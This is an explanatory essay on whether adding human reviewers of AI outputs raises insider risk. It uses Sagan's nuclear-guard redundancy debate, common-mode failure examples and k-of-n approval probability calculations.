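# When an added reviewer is an added insider: guards, human review of AI outputs, and the risk of widening access

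## Reviewers, insiders and redundancy: the basic ideas

Human review of AI outputs means having people check what an AI system produces, before or after anyone relies on it. People grade chatbot answers, read conversations that a filter has flagged, confirm face-recognition matches and approve the steps that software agents take. One reviewer can miss things, so organisations often add another. But each added reviewer also sees the material and has a say in what happens to it, and could leak the material or take a bribe to decide a certain way. Specialists in nuclear security have argued about a version of this problem since 2004, when the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards can make nuclear sites less secure.

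The EU's AI Act provides a clear example in its rules on remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a stored list. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

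Suppose a company runs a system like this at its entrances, and the system matches a visitor to a name on the list. A tired employee checking the match alone might confirm a wrong one, and a guard would then stop the wrong person. Adding a second checker means that both have to make the mistake before that happens. But now two employees know that a certain person was at a certain door at a certain hour, and either could tell a newspaper or a violent ex-husband, however diligent the other is. The added check therefore makes confirming a false match less likely and a leak more likely. Which matters more depends on how often checkers make mistakes, how often they leak information, and how much harm a leak would do.

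### Insiders, loyal and otherwise

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a protected thing, or with authority over decisions about it. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines an insider as a person with authorised access who "could commit, or facilitate" a harmful act, so even a guard with a spotless thirty-year record is an insider. The guide lists access, authority and knowledge as the advantages an insider has over an outsider, and any one of them may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant might still have the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who used to have access. That makes sense for reviewers, who can remember what they read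 after they leave the job.

A compromised reviewer is one whose access or judgement serves someone else's ends. The reviewer need not intend harm. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, but it also describes an "unwitting insider", someone an adversary exploits without their knowledge. Its example is a person who clicks a link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source and so gives the attacker a working login. By the same reasoning, an honest reviewer is compromised for as long as a thief is using the reviewer's account.

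The guide separates passive insider adversaries, who only supply information to others, from active ones, who might disable an alarm or open a door. A reviewer who photographs a screen for an outsider is close to the passive kind, while one who approves a dangerous output for money is active.

### Redundancy, and what the multiplication leaves out

Redundancy means having more people or parts than a task needs, so that the whole still works if one fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge aircraft safety, traces the engineering principle to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting whatever answer most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

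Jonathan Bendor, in *Parallel Systems*, a work on redundancy in government, imagined a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails independently one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If two reviewers each miss one bad output in ten, and their misses are also independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. Downer explains that regulators came to rely on this calculation because they want failure rates too low for any laboratory test to demonstrate, whereas engineers can test single parts to a modest standard and multiply the results.

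Everything hangs on the assumption of independence. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The cause was volcanic ash, which clogged every engine alike. (They restarted once the aircraft had dropped out of the cloud.)

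Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats all the supposedly independent parts at once. Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014), which takes its wording from the IAEA, defines it slightly more loosely, as two or more parts failing in the same manner from one cause. Identical parts are especially prone to it. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down, passing control to an identical backup, which did the same a few milliseconds later. People can be the common cause too. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same maintenance staff had serviced all three engines and left the seals off the oil lines of each.

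The NASA engineer Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. If this proportion holds for Bendor's car, each circuit still fails one time in ten, but one time in a hundred a common cause disables every circuit. Two circuits then fail together about 1.8 times in a hundred, where the simple calculation gave 1. A third circuit lowers this only to about 1.1, where the simple calculation gave 0.1, and further circuits make almost no difference. Among reviewers, the common cause might be a supervisor who can pressure the whole team, or an administrator's password that opens every reviewer's account.

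The brake sum also leaves out the damage one part can do while all the others are working perfectly, and this gap matters more for the added reviewer. A failed brake does nothing, so the sum counts only the occasions when no part works. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave plenty of thrust, but shrapnel had cut all three hydraulic systems and the crew could barely steer.

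Downer makes the point with an invented aeroplane that can fly on any one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance that both fail without exploding is about 0.8 per cent and the chance of at least one explosion is about 2 per cent, a total of 2.8 per cent. With four engines, the chance that all fail without exploding is almost zero, but the chance of at least one explosion rises to just under 4 per cent because there are more engines that can explode, so the aeroplane with more backup is more dangerous.

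This is also why a careless reviewer and a compromised one need separate treatment. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) groups malicious, complacent and unintentional acts under insider threat, which is reasonable for a security manager who has to deal with the damage whatever its origin. But the grouping hides the difference that matters most when deciding whether to add a reviewer. A reviewer who errs or slackens is like the brake: something gets past, and a colleague may still catch it. A compromised reviewer can be like the exploding engine, and the failure isn't random, since the IAEA notes that insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment.

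Slackness can make redundancy backfire even when nobody is disloyal. Sagan lists "social shirking", in which people put in less effort because they believe others will do the work, as a danger in its own right. The danger of an added insider is different: the reviewer may leak, or may be bribed, threatened, fooled or hacked. Honest mistakes and slackness matter here only when they change what such a reviewer can get away with. For example, if one of two approvers signs everything without reading it, an attacker needs to bribe only the other.

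### Four powers a reviewer may hold

How much harm a compromised reviewer can do alone depends on what the job allows. *View access* is the ability to see, and so to leak, the material under review. Someone who grades a chatbot's answers has view access to the conversations that contain them. *Approval power* is the ability to let an output or action through, alone or with others. The two people who confirm a face match share this power. *Blocking power* is the ability to stop what others would let through. In the European Commission's text, Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or similar means. *Editing power* is the ability to change the output, its label or the record of the decision, as when a grader marks an answer as harmful or writes a better one for the model to learn from.

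Adding a reviewer affects these powers differently. Two people can share a decision, but they cannot divide view access in the same way. If both need to read the whole file, either can leak all of it.

Under k-of-n approval, at least k of n reviewers must agree before something goes through. With exactly two checkers, the European face-match rule is 2-of-2. A bribed checker cannot get a false match through alone but can block a true one, because each checker has a veto. Under a 1-of-2 rule, either checker could approve a match even if the other objected. An organisation that adds a reviewer has to decide whether it is more worried about wrongful approvals or wrongful blocks, and the answer may differ between a bank transfer and a warning about a planned attack.

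Editing power is awkward because an insider can use it to hide their use of the other powers. The IAEA describes an insider who falsifies records to remove small amounts of nuclear material repeatedly without detection. A reviewer who can alter the log of approvals could hide their actions in a similar way.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to act on a protected thing, or to be alone with it, without a second authorised person. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) describes the rule as routine in the handling of nuclear weapons and adds that Russia's weapons guards work in threes. The rule is easy to confuse with double approval. The European checkers must verify a match *separately*, which keeps one from swaying the other, but the article doesn't require either to watch the other, so each may well be alone with the data. Under a two-person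 rule they would watch each other, but their judgements would probably be less independent.

The other rule is least access, which gives each person only the access that the task requires. It limits view access, which approval rules do not. For instance, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the company disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers. This removes the link to the account but not what users have typed about themselves, and Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

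### Who reviews AI outputs

Raters are one kind of reviewer. They are paid to label or score data or AI outputs, often for use in training. The raters for Gemini, Google's assistant, see a subset of users' chats. They decide whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest better ones. The user has already received the original answer by then, so raters have no approval power over it, but they influence later versions of the model. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity, which leaves a long time for the chats to leak.

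Content moderators see material that may break a service's rules and decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes the usual arrangement, in which automated classifiers and users flag material, staff may then review it, and the company can restrict the account.

Staff who read flagged chats do related work but see more context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when software flags a conversation as possibly violent, trained staff look at the content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case up for closer review, or find a violation, after which the company may ban the user. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The company limits reviewers' access to user information and requires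 them to work in secure systems and keep what they see confidential.

It also lets users appeal, but appeals correct only one kind of abuse. A user who loses an account to a dishonest reviewer has reason to complain. When a dishonest reviewer dismisses a flag, the flagged user has no reason to complain, and the possible victim does not know that there was a flag.

Some reviewers approve an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks such as browsing, buying or sending messages, and often its only reviewer is the user. Google warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely and interrupt if necessary. The user sees what the agent shows of its work and decides whether it continues. When the data and money are the user's own, the user has little opportunity to betray anyone. But an employee who supervises an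 agent inside a company's systems can see the employer's files and may be able to approve a payment.

Outside evaluators come from another organisation, and an AI developer gives them access to its systems or records for assessment. Depending on the terms, they may see unreleased models, test results or internal documents. They usually decide what to conclude and report about the system rather than whether to approve single outputs, and their decisions can affect whether the developer releases it. Visiting inspectors at nuclear sites are a close parallel. The IAEA tells operators to treat them, along with vendors and contractors, as potential insider threats, although the operator employs none of them. By that standard, an outside evaluator with a login to the developer's systems is also an insider.

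## Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security, and the replies

Before 2001, American nuclear power plants had to prepare for only a small attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", the size and kind of attacking force that a plant must be able to defeat. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, this was a single team of three attackers and one "passive" insider, who could tell them about the plant but would not join the assault. Probe International complained in *The NRC* (2002) that the agency required only five guards per plant.

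After the attacks of 11 September 2001, plants rushed to put more guards on duty, and experts urged Congress to go further. In April 2003 the NRC raised the design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defeat. The number of attackers it assumes is secret, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the new threat included more attackers with a wider range of weapons. Bunn noted reports that the number was still far below the four teams of four or five men who carried out the September attacks. Critics wanted the threat raised further, and Brian (2004), of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told the NRC in *Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian* that it was "dumbed-down".

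*Risk Analysis* published Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* in the middle of this argument, in August 2004, with four short replies in the same issue. A fifth followed in 2006. Sagan could see why officials wanted more guards. After a disaster, leaders have to show staff and the public that they are acting, and hiring guards is the simplest way to do that. But Sagan argued that nobody can be sure the obvious response is right when the cause of the problem is uncertain.

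### How a guard can be like an exploding engine

Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* quotes a passage in which Sagan says that many social scientists and security analysts wanted organisations to copy engineers' use of backup parts. Sagan objected that parts designed to be independent may still affect each other in use, and that an extra part may even start the failure that disables all the others.

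Sagan had described a case like this in an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, and Forden (2009) retells it in a blog post also titled *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. The US Strategic Air Command worried that if its early-warning radar base at Thule, in Greenland, stopped reporting, headquarters would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had broken. The command therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead, so that someone could ask the crew whether the base was still there. The bomber later crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, and the United States might have responded to an attack that had never happened.

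A guard can fail in a similar way. Suppose a plant goes from five guards to ten. Each new guard can help fight off an attack, but also learns the patrol times, carries a weapon and has a reason to be near the gate. A new guard who works for the attackers could let them in or shoot the people inside, as Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in 1984. The more people a plant hires, the more likely it is to hire a traitor. One traitor may defeat the whole force even if the other nine guards do their jobs well, which makes the traitor a common-mode failure in Sagan's terms.

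The old design basis threat allowed for at most one insider, however many people worked at the plant. If Sagan is right, the number of insiders an attacker can hope for depends partly on the plant's hiring.

Sagan's argument can also apply to newcomers who are not guards. Forden applied it to a press report that Pakistan might be keeping some nuclear weapons in a second, secret arsenal. Forden strongly doubted the report but asked what would follow if it were true. Guards at the secret depot would have orders to admit the technicians who came to assemble the weapons, but would not recognise them. Air bases would need a procedure for admitting an unfamiliar unit that said it was carrying nuclear weapons. Extremists could pose as either group, or as an American team with permission to take the weapons to safety.

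Sagan illustrated the trade-off with jet engines, much as Downer later did with the hypothetical aeroplane. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the aircraft, while Downer assumed 10 per cent.

Let *p* be the chance that an engine fails during a flight, and *c* the share of failures that are catastrophic. Each engine then has a chance *cp* of failing catastrophically and a chance (1 − *c*)*p* of failing quietly, without harming anything else. An aircraft with *n* engines crashes if at least one fails catastrophically, which has probability 1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. It also crashes if all of them fail quietly, which has probability ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ. These two things cannot happen on the same flight, so the chance of a crash is their sum:

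1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ + ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ

To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that each engine fails on one flight in ten, far more often than any real engine does. If 40 per cent of those failures are catastrophic, which is Sagan's figure, each engine has a 4 per cent chance of failing catastrophically on a given flight and a 6 per cent chance of failing quietly.

| Engines | All fail quietly | At least one fails catastrophically | Chance of a crash |
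|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 7.84% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 11.53% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 15.07% | 15.1% |

The aircraft is safest with two engines. The second engine removes 5.6 percentage points of quiet risk and adds 3.8 points of catastrophic risk, so total risk falls. A third adds almost as much catastrophic risk as the second did, but only about a third of a point of quiet risk is left for it to remove.

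For two engines the formula simplifies to 2*cp* + (1 − 2*c*)*p*², so even a second engine reduces the risk only when the catastrophic share, *c*, is below one half, however reliable the engines are. Sagan's 40 per cent is not far below that limit. A third engine helps only when the share is much smaller. If one engine in ten fails, the share must be below about 8 per cent, and if one in a thousand fails, below about 0.1 per cent. The more reliable the engines, the weaker the case for a third. This fits Sagan's report that Boeing calculated for the 777 that, because modern engines were so reliable, two would carry a lower risk of serious accidents than three or more.

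Sagan warned that it is often hard to know when to stop adding safeguards, because nobody can predict the probability of very rare events. Airlines fly enough engines to count the failures, but a plant manager has no comparable record of guards turning traitor. A later engineering paper, *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, proposes a "redundancy–relevance boundary", which shows a designer how much backup is still worth having as shared failures become more common, but applying it to guards would require knowing how common traitors are.

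Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Drawing on airlines' experience with jet engines, Yellman distinguished two types of related failure. In a cascading failure, one part damages another, as when a DC-10's tail engine damaged its hydraulics. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside the system disables several parts at once, as when volcanic ash disabled a Boeing 747's engines.

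This distinction matters for Sagan's argument, although his term "common-mode" covers both types. An external cause such as the ash cloud limits how much good a backup can do, but it cannot by itself make four engines more dangerous than two, because extra engines do not make a volcano more likely to erupt. Cascading failures can make four engines more dangerous, because every added engine is another place where one might start. A guard who lets attackers in is like the exploding engine. A corrupt head of security who can order the whole shift to stand down is more like the ash cloud, because hiring more guards will not protect the plant from that person or make that person more likely to be corrupt.

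### Shirking and overcompensation

Sagan's other two dangers can weaken a force even when everyone in it is loyal. Social shirking, or leaving the work to others, arises because guards, unlike engines, know that they have colleagues. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure, though one crash cannot prove it.

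Overcompensation means using up a gain in safety by taking more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold weather would stop a rubber ring from sealing a joint. Four senior managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring behind the first, but the cold had stiffened both rings.

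Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will get round any security rule that slows their work. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and post long passwords within easy reach. An attacker who finds one of these passwords then has a loyal employee's access.

### What a larger force can do about a traitor

Bunn agreed with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance, and added that the same is true wherever an organisation decides how many people to assign to a critical task. He also described other ways extra guards can do harm, especially when a plant adds them in a hurry. If it covers the extra shifts with overtime, the guards get tired and their morale may suffer. If many plants recruit at once, they compete for the same people, and may lower their standards, shorten training and check backgrounds less thoroughly. Companies worried about profits may also hold down pay,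 making guards feel undervalued. Bunn cites interviews with guards, among other sources, as evidence that all of this was happening at some American plants after 2001. The pressure on pay could have been widespread, since 87 per cent of the guards at critical infrastructure worked in the private sector, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Guarding America* (2005).

Weaker vetting makes Sagan's problem worse than the engine formula suggests. In the formula, every engine is equally likely to explode, but a plant that hires thirty guards in a month may vet them less carefully and end up with worse guards. More careful vetting would reduce this risk without removing it. In a 2017 interview with Stanford News, Sagan, who had by then worked with Bunn on a book about insider threats, called it a common error to assume that background checks solve the insider problem.

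Bunn's first objection to Sagan is that a larger force can do more to stop a traitor within it. A small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. A site might need to staff a gate, an alarm panel and a vault at the same time. Three guards would each have to work alone, but six could work in pairs, so a traitor at the vault would have a colleague beside them. An attacker would have twice as many people to try to bribe, but bribing one of them would no longer be enough to open the vault.

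Bunn's other example is a gunfight in which five guards face three attackers, numbers that match the old American figures. If one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four, and the plant is in serious danger. If there are twenty guards and one changes sides, the fight becomes nineteen against four, and the traitor should make little difference. Sagan's engine formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that one explosion destroys the aircraft however many engines it has.

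The larger force is also more likely to contain a traitor. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being one, the chance of at least one traitor is 4.9 per cent among five guards and 18.2 per cent among twenty. The larger force may still be safer in a gunfight, because a single traitor can do much less harm among twenty guards than among five. It is less safe if the traitor sells the patrol schedule, because the nineteen loyal guards cannot undo the leak. Bunn himself points out that even the best guard force is useless if nobody detects the attackers, and a traitor at the alarm panel might be able to prevent detection.

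Bunn also thought guards would be much more likely to stand and fight if their force were large enough to win. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would be hopelessly outgunned in an attack and would probably run, and that they expected their colleagues to run too.

### The shape of the shirking curve

Bunn then varied Sagan's numbers for social shirking. Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 per cent effective each, three are 45 per cent effective each, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and then tried the milder figure of 0.95. He also tried a version in which a lone guard at a large site is only 10 per cent effective, but each added guard makes everyone 1.2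 times as effective until there are ten guards, after which effectiveness slowly declines.

The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if one success is enough and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
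| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

The best number of guards is two with subtraction but five when Bunn multiplies by the same 15 per cent, and in that case ten guards still do better than one. In the other two versions, adding a sixth guard to a plant with five would do little or no harm to security.

Institutional Investor presents the 75 and 15 per cent figures as research findings about how often witnesses to a crime call the police. Bunn treats them as assumptions and says there is no public data on how strong these effects are among guards. He finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, so people with experience of the work evidently do not think six guards are worthless. This is a weak argument against Sagan, who suspected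 that officials hire guards without finding out whether they help. But subtraction has its own problem, because a seventh guard would reduce everyone's effectiveness to minus 15 per cent.

Bunn also doubted that a single percentage was the right measure of effectiveness. A force that is highly effective against three attackers may be hopeless against ten. An extra guard may therefore add almost nothing against the small team but decide the outcome against the large one, and a graph of effectiveness against one fixed threat would not show this.

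He thought people could measure the true curve empirically. He asked, "is there an elbow in the curve, and are we there yet?" This question could not be answered with computer models. Plant designers used software called ASSESS, which simulated battles between guards and terrorists using data on past fights between small military units. The program did not explicitly represent shirking, so adding guards predictably improved the result.

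Mock attacks were more promising. American plants already had to hold them, with guards and pretend attackers using more sophisticated versions of laser-tag weapons. Bunn proposed comparing the results across guard forces of different sizes. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guards were unlikely to take their own shirking seriously as a problem. More data has since become available because mock attacks are more frequent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant had one about every eight years before 2001 and about every three years afterwards.

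Exercises like these would probably underestimate shirking, as Bunn recognised, because the guards know when a test is happening. If the organisers secretly told one guard to change sides, the exercises could give a fair idea of how much damage one traitor does in a gunfight. But they could not show how often real guards turn traitor, which is the number Sagan's main argument depends on most.

### Whether guards are spare parts at all

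Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, rejected the whole comparison and held that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security. The reason, which Ghaffarzadegan gives in *How a System Backfires*, is that a spare part has to be able to do the job, and one guard cannot necessarily do what the plant needs. If it takes ten guards to fight off an attack, none of the ten is a spare, just as a four-engined aircraft has no spare engine if it needs all four to stay in the air. Apostolakis preferred a "risk-informed" approach to terrorism, which generally means estimating the likelihood and harm of each kind of attack and spending money accordingly.

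This objection to the engine analogy is good for guards but weaker for people who review AI outputs. For example, one trained employee can compare a face with a photograph, so a second employee who does the same is a spare.

Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, thought that a plant's culture matters more than its number of guards, so the argument about numbers missed the point. He wanted someone to assess each plant's culture and support those with a "generative" one, his term for an organisation where people pass on bad news freely and act on it. At the many plants without such a culture, he thought more guards were unlikely to improve much. The same reasoning would apply to traitors. If a guard starts asking odd questions about the alarm system, having more colleagues around helps only if one of them reports it.

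*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) raises a concern closer to overcompensation. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. To be safe, they have to think about how staff operate a system as well as how engineers designed it. The *Challenger* managers took comfort from the second O-ring in the design, but nobody had tested the two rings together in cold as severe as on launch day.

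### A simulated guard force

Ghaffarzadegan tried to test Sagan's argument by simulation, first in a 2007 conference paper and then in a journal article, Ghaffarzadegan (2008). The simulation used system dynamics, in which a computer tracks several quantities month by month as each affects the others.

The simulated country has two risky facilities that each need five fully effective guards. It starts with eight guards instead of ten, so security is at 80 per cent of the desired level. Managers hire in proportion to the gap they perceive, but they take about six months to notice a change and about three to hire. The budget covers about sixty guards. If none of Sagan's problems arise, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

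Ghaffarzadegan then added infiltrators to the simulation. The managers can supervise only ten guards, however many they hire, and the chance that any one guard is an infiltrator rises as the force grows beyond that number. The chance is 0.05 per cent with ten guards, 0.1 per cent with eleven, 1 per cent with twelve and 1.5 per cent with twenty. Infiltrators make the terrorists stronger, so the facilities need more guards. In the simulation, security improved for a while but began to fall before it reached the desired level. The managers responded by hiring more guards, whom they were even less able to supervise, until the money ran out.

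The equations in the 2007 paper show that much of this fall comes from the chosen numbers. One infiltrator makes the terrorists eleven times as strong. Twelve guards with a 1 per cent chance each amount, on average, to 0.12 of an infiltrator, which makes the terrorists 2.2 times as strong, so the facilities need 22 guards instead of ten. Once the infiltration has had its full effect, security drops from 99 per cent of what the country needs with eleven guards to 55 per cent with twelve. It is hard to believe that adding a twelfth guard would reduce any real force's security so sharply. Bunn would also object to the strength of the infiltrator, since in his example one traitor among twenty guards hardly matters.

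Shirking alone did not make security collapse. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards are 70 per cent effective when there are 1.2 times as many as necessary, 60 per cent effective at 1.5 times, and never less than 55 per cent effective. If ten diligent guards are needed, twelve guards who shirk do the work of only 8.4. But the managers keep hiring, and somewhat more than seventeen guards do the work of ten. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that shirking is wasteful and worsens infiltration, because the extra hiring brings in extra infiltrators.

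That result depends on effectiveness having a floor, here 55 per cent. Ghaffarzadegan reports that other curves lead to the same overall behaviour as long as effectiveness levels off above zero. In Sagan's version, effectiveness reaches zero at six guards, so hiring more guards could not make up for the loss.

To represent overcompensation, Ghaffarzadegan let managers open more facilities when they felt secure and use them less when they did not. Overcompensation alone led to more guards and more facilities, with security staying near the desired level. When he combined it with infiltration, the fall in security was milder at first because worried managers cut back. Over a longer period, overcompensation was more dangerous. In six-year simulations with four levels of initial terrorist strength, security eventually fell in every case. When the terrorists were weak, managers felt confident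 enough to expand, and in time they had more guards than they could supervise.

Only infiltration, then, could start a fall in security, and only because supervision stayed fixed while the force grew. As a remedy, Ghaffarzadegan tried increasing supervision along with the force. In the example above, each of the twelve guards would then have had a 0.05 per cent chance of being an infiltrator, and the facilities would have needed 10.6 guards instead of 22. By supervision he meant better management and systems, which need not involve more people. Hiring more supervisors would add insiders again, and these would have authority over the guards.

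Ghaffarzadegan's simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent. If infiltration rises steeply once managers can no longer monitor everyone, and if even a small chance of an infiltrator greatly helps the attackers, then hiring guards to close a security gap can widen it. Ghaffarzadegan chose simulation because security data are so hard to get, and he had to make up the infiltration rates himself. His claim that the results support two of Sagan's hypotheses, on common-mode failure and shirking, is therefore too strong if it means that they are evidence about real guards. To find out whether this happens at real plants, researchers could start by comparing the number of guards per supervisor with how often the plant catches a guard stealing or passing on information.

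## Calculating when one more reviewer raises the risk

An engine in Sagan's model can cause a catastrophe in only one way, by exploding. A compromised reviewer can do several kinds of harm, and adding reviewers makes some kinds easier and others harder, so each power a reviewer holds needs a separate calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a given reviewer is compromised in a given year, and assume for now that reviewers are compromised independently.

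View access is the simplest case. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers is compromised, and so may leak, has the same form as the chance of at least one explosion among *n* engines:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 per cent, this comes to 4.9 per cent for five reviewers, as it did for five guards, and 63 per cent for a hundred, whatever the voting rule. The same formula applies to editing if each reviewer can change a label or log alone. If a colleague has to countersign every change, editing works like approval.

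Under *k*-of-*n* approval, an attacker needs *k* compromised reviewers to get a harmful output approved. The chance that exactly *j* out of *n* are compromised is C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people from *n*. Summing this from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n* gives the chance of a wrongful approval. To block a harmless output, an attacker needs *n* − *k* + 1 compromised reviewers, which leaves fewer than *k* to approve it, so the sum starts at *j* = *n* − *k* + 1. The table shows the results for five reviewers with *q* at 1 per cent.

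| Approvals needed out of five | Wrongful approval | Wrongful block | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1 in 20 million | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Requiring all five to agree almost rules out a wrongful approval but makes a wrongful block as likely as a leak.

### Choosing how many must agree

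In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) did the same calculation for honest mistakes. They studied committees that accept or reject investment projects, some good and some bad, and proved that if the number of approvals needed stays the same, a larger committee accepts more projects of both kinds. An organisation that keeps a "two must agree" rule while its team grows is therefore loosening the rule without meaning to. With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance of a wrongful approval is 0.01 per cent with two reviewers, 0.03 per cent with three and 0.1 per cent with five.

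They also showed that the best number of approvals rises as the committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. If members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, the best number rises by about one for every two new members. That assumption fits bribery reasonably well, since an attacker can pay a reviewer to vote either way.

The tiny numbers in the table hold only if loyal reviewers never make mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* shows that if each of two reviewers approves a bad project with probability *p*, the pair approves it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) when either may approve and *p*² when both must. Suppose that 1 per cent of reviewers are compromised and approve every harmful output, while loyal reviewers miss 20 per cent of them. Then *p* is 20.8 per cent, and a harmful output gets past both reviewers 4.3 per cent of the time,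 compared with 4 per cent if nobody were compromised. Of that 4.3 per cent, pairs of compromised reviewers account for only 0.01 percentage points, while a compromised reviewer paired with a loyal one who misses the problem accounts for 0.4 points, about forty times as much. An attacker who has bribed one reviewer can also try repeatedly. If the loyal reviewer has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing each attempt, the attacker has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

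The closest work on disloyalty concerns cryptocurrency wallets, which can require several secret keys before money moves. In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) assumed that each key could be safe, lost (nobody has it), leaked (the owner and an attacker both have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). Reviewers can fail in the same ways. A reviewer who falls ill is like a lost key. One who doesn't know that someone else is using their account is like a leaked key, and one who takes bribes is like a stolen key, because the attacker gains a vote and the organisation loses it.

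Eyal found that a second key often makes things worse. If the chances of loss and leakage differ by less than the chance of theft, the owner should use one key and ignore the other. If theft is the only danger, going from an odd number of keys to the next even number brings no gain. Requiring two bribable reviewers to agree, instead of relying on one, cuts the chance of a wrongful approval from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent but raises the chance of a wrongful block to 2 per cent. Adding a third reviewer and letting any two approve brings both chances to 0.03 per cent.

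A larger group can make up for less reliable members. In one of Eyal's comparisons, where every key had a 1 per cent chance of loss, a set of seven keys that each had a 3 per cent chance of theft failed about a tenth as often as a set of three that each had a 1 per cent chance. This answers Bunn's worry about hurried hiring as far as decisions go, as long as the number of required approvals grows with the team. But the larger group raises the risk of leaks, since seven such people are about seven times as likely to include a leaker as the three better ones.

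Eyal treats a stolen wallet and a locked one as equally bad. Reviewers' employers usually won't. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, choose the number of signatures by expected loss, which means multiplying the cost of each bad outcome by its chance and adding up the results. If *u* is the chance that the owner can gather enough signatures, *a* the chance that an attacker can, and *V* the value of the wallet, the owner tries to minimise

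½*Vua* + *V*(1 − *u*)

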